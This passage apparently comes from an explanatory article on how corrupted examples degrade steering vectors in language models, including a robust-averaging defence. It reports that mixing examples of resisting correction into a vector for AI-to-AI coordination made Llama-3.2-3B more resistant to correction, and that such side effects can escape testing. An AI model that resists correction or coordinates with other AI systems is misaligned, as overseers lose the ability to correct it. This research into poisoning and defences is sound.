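With 20% of the labels reversed, the vector keeps its direction but has only 60% of its length. Anderson and colleagues found this pattern, with a much shorter vector that pointed in nearly the same direction. A developer could correct most of the damage by increasing the steering strength. Replacing some examples with random strings of characters also shortened the vector but usually had little effect on behaviour.

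Examples of a different behaviour did more harm. The resulting vector is roughly (1 − *e*)*d* + *e b*, where *b* is the other behaviour's own steering vector, so it points partly towards *b*. In Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers mixed examples of resisting correction into a vector meant to make the model coordinate with other AI systems. As the share of these examples grew, the vector became worse at its intended job and made the model more resistant to correction. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, the same mixture weakened the intended behaviour but didn't increase resistance to correction.

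Steering generally still worked when 10% to 20% of the examples were corrupted, but it could get sharply worse beyond that. Consistent errors did more harm than random ones, as in Krestnikov's experiments.

Anderson and colleagues could undo much of the damage by replacing the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to examples far from the centre. This worked well for random text and swapped labels, except when the corrupted share reached about 40%. It was less reliable when the two behaviours were similar, as with seeking power and seeking wealth, because the method could give less weight to the good examples than to the bad ones. Similar behaviours are also harder to catch by testing. The intended behaviour changed little and sometimes grew stronger, so a developer who checked only that behaviour could miss the unintended one that came with it.
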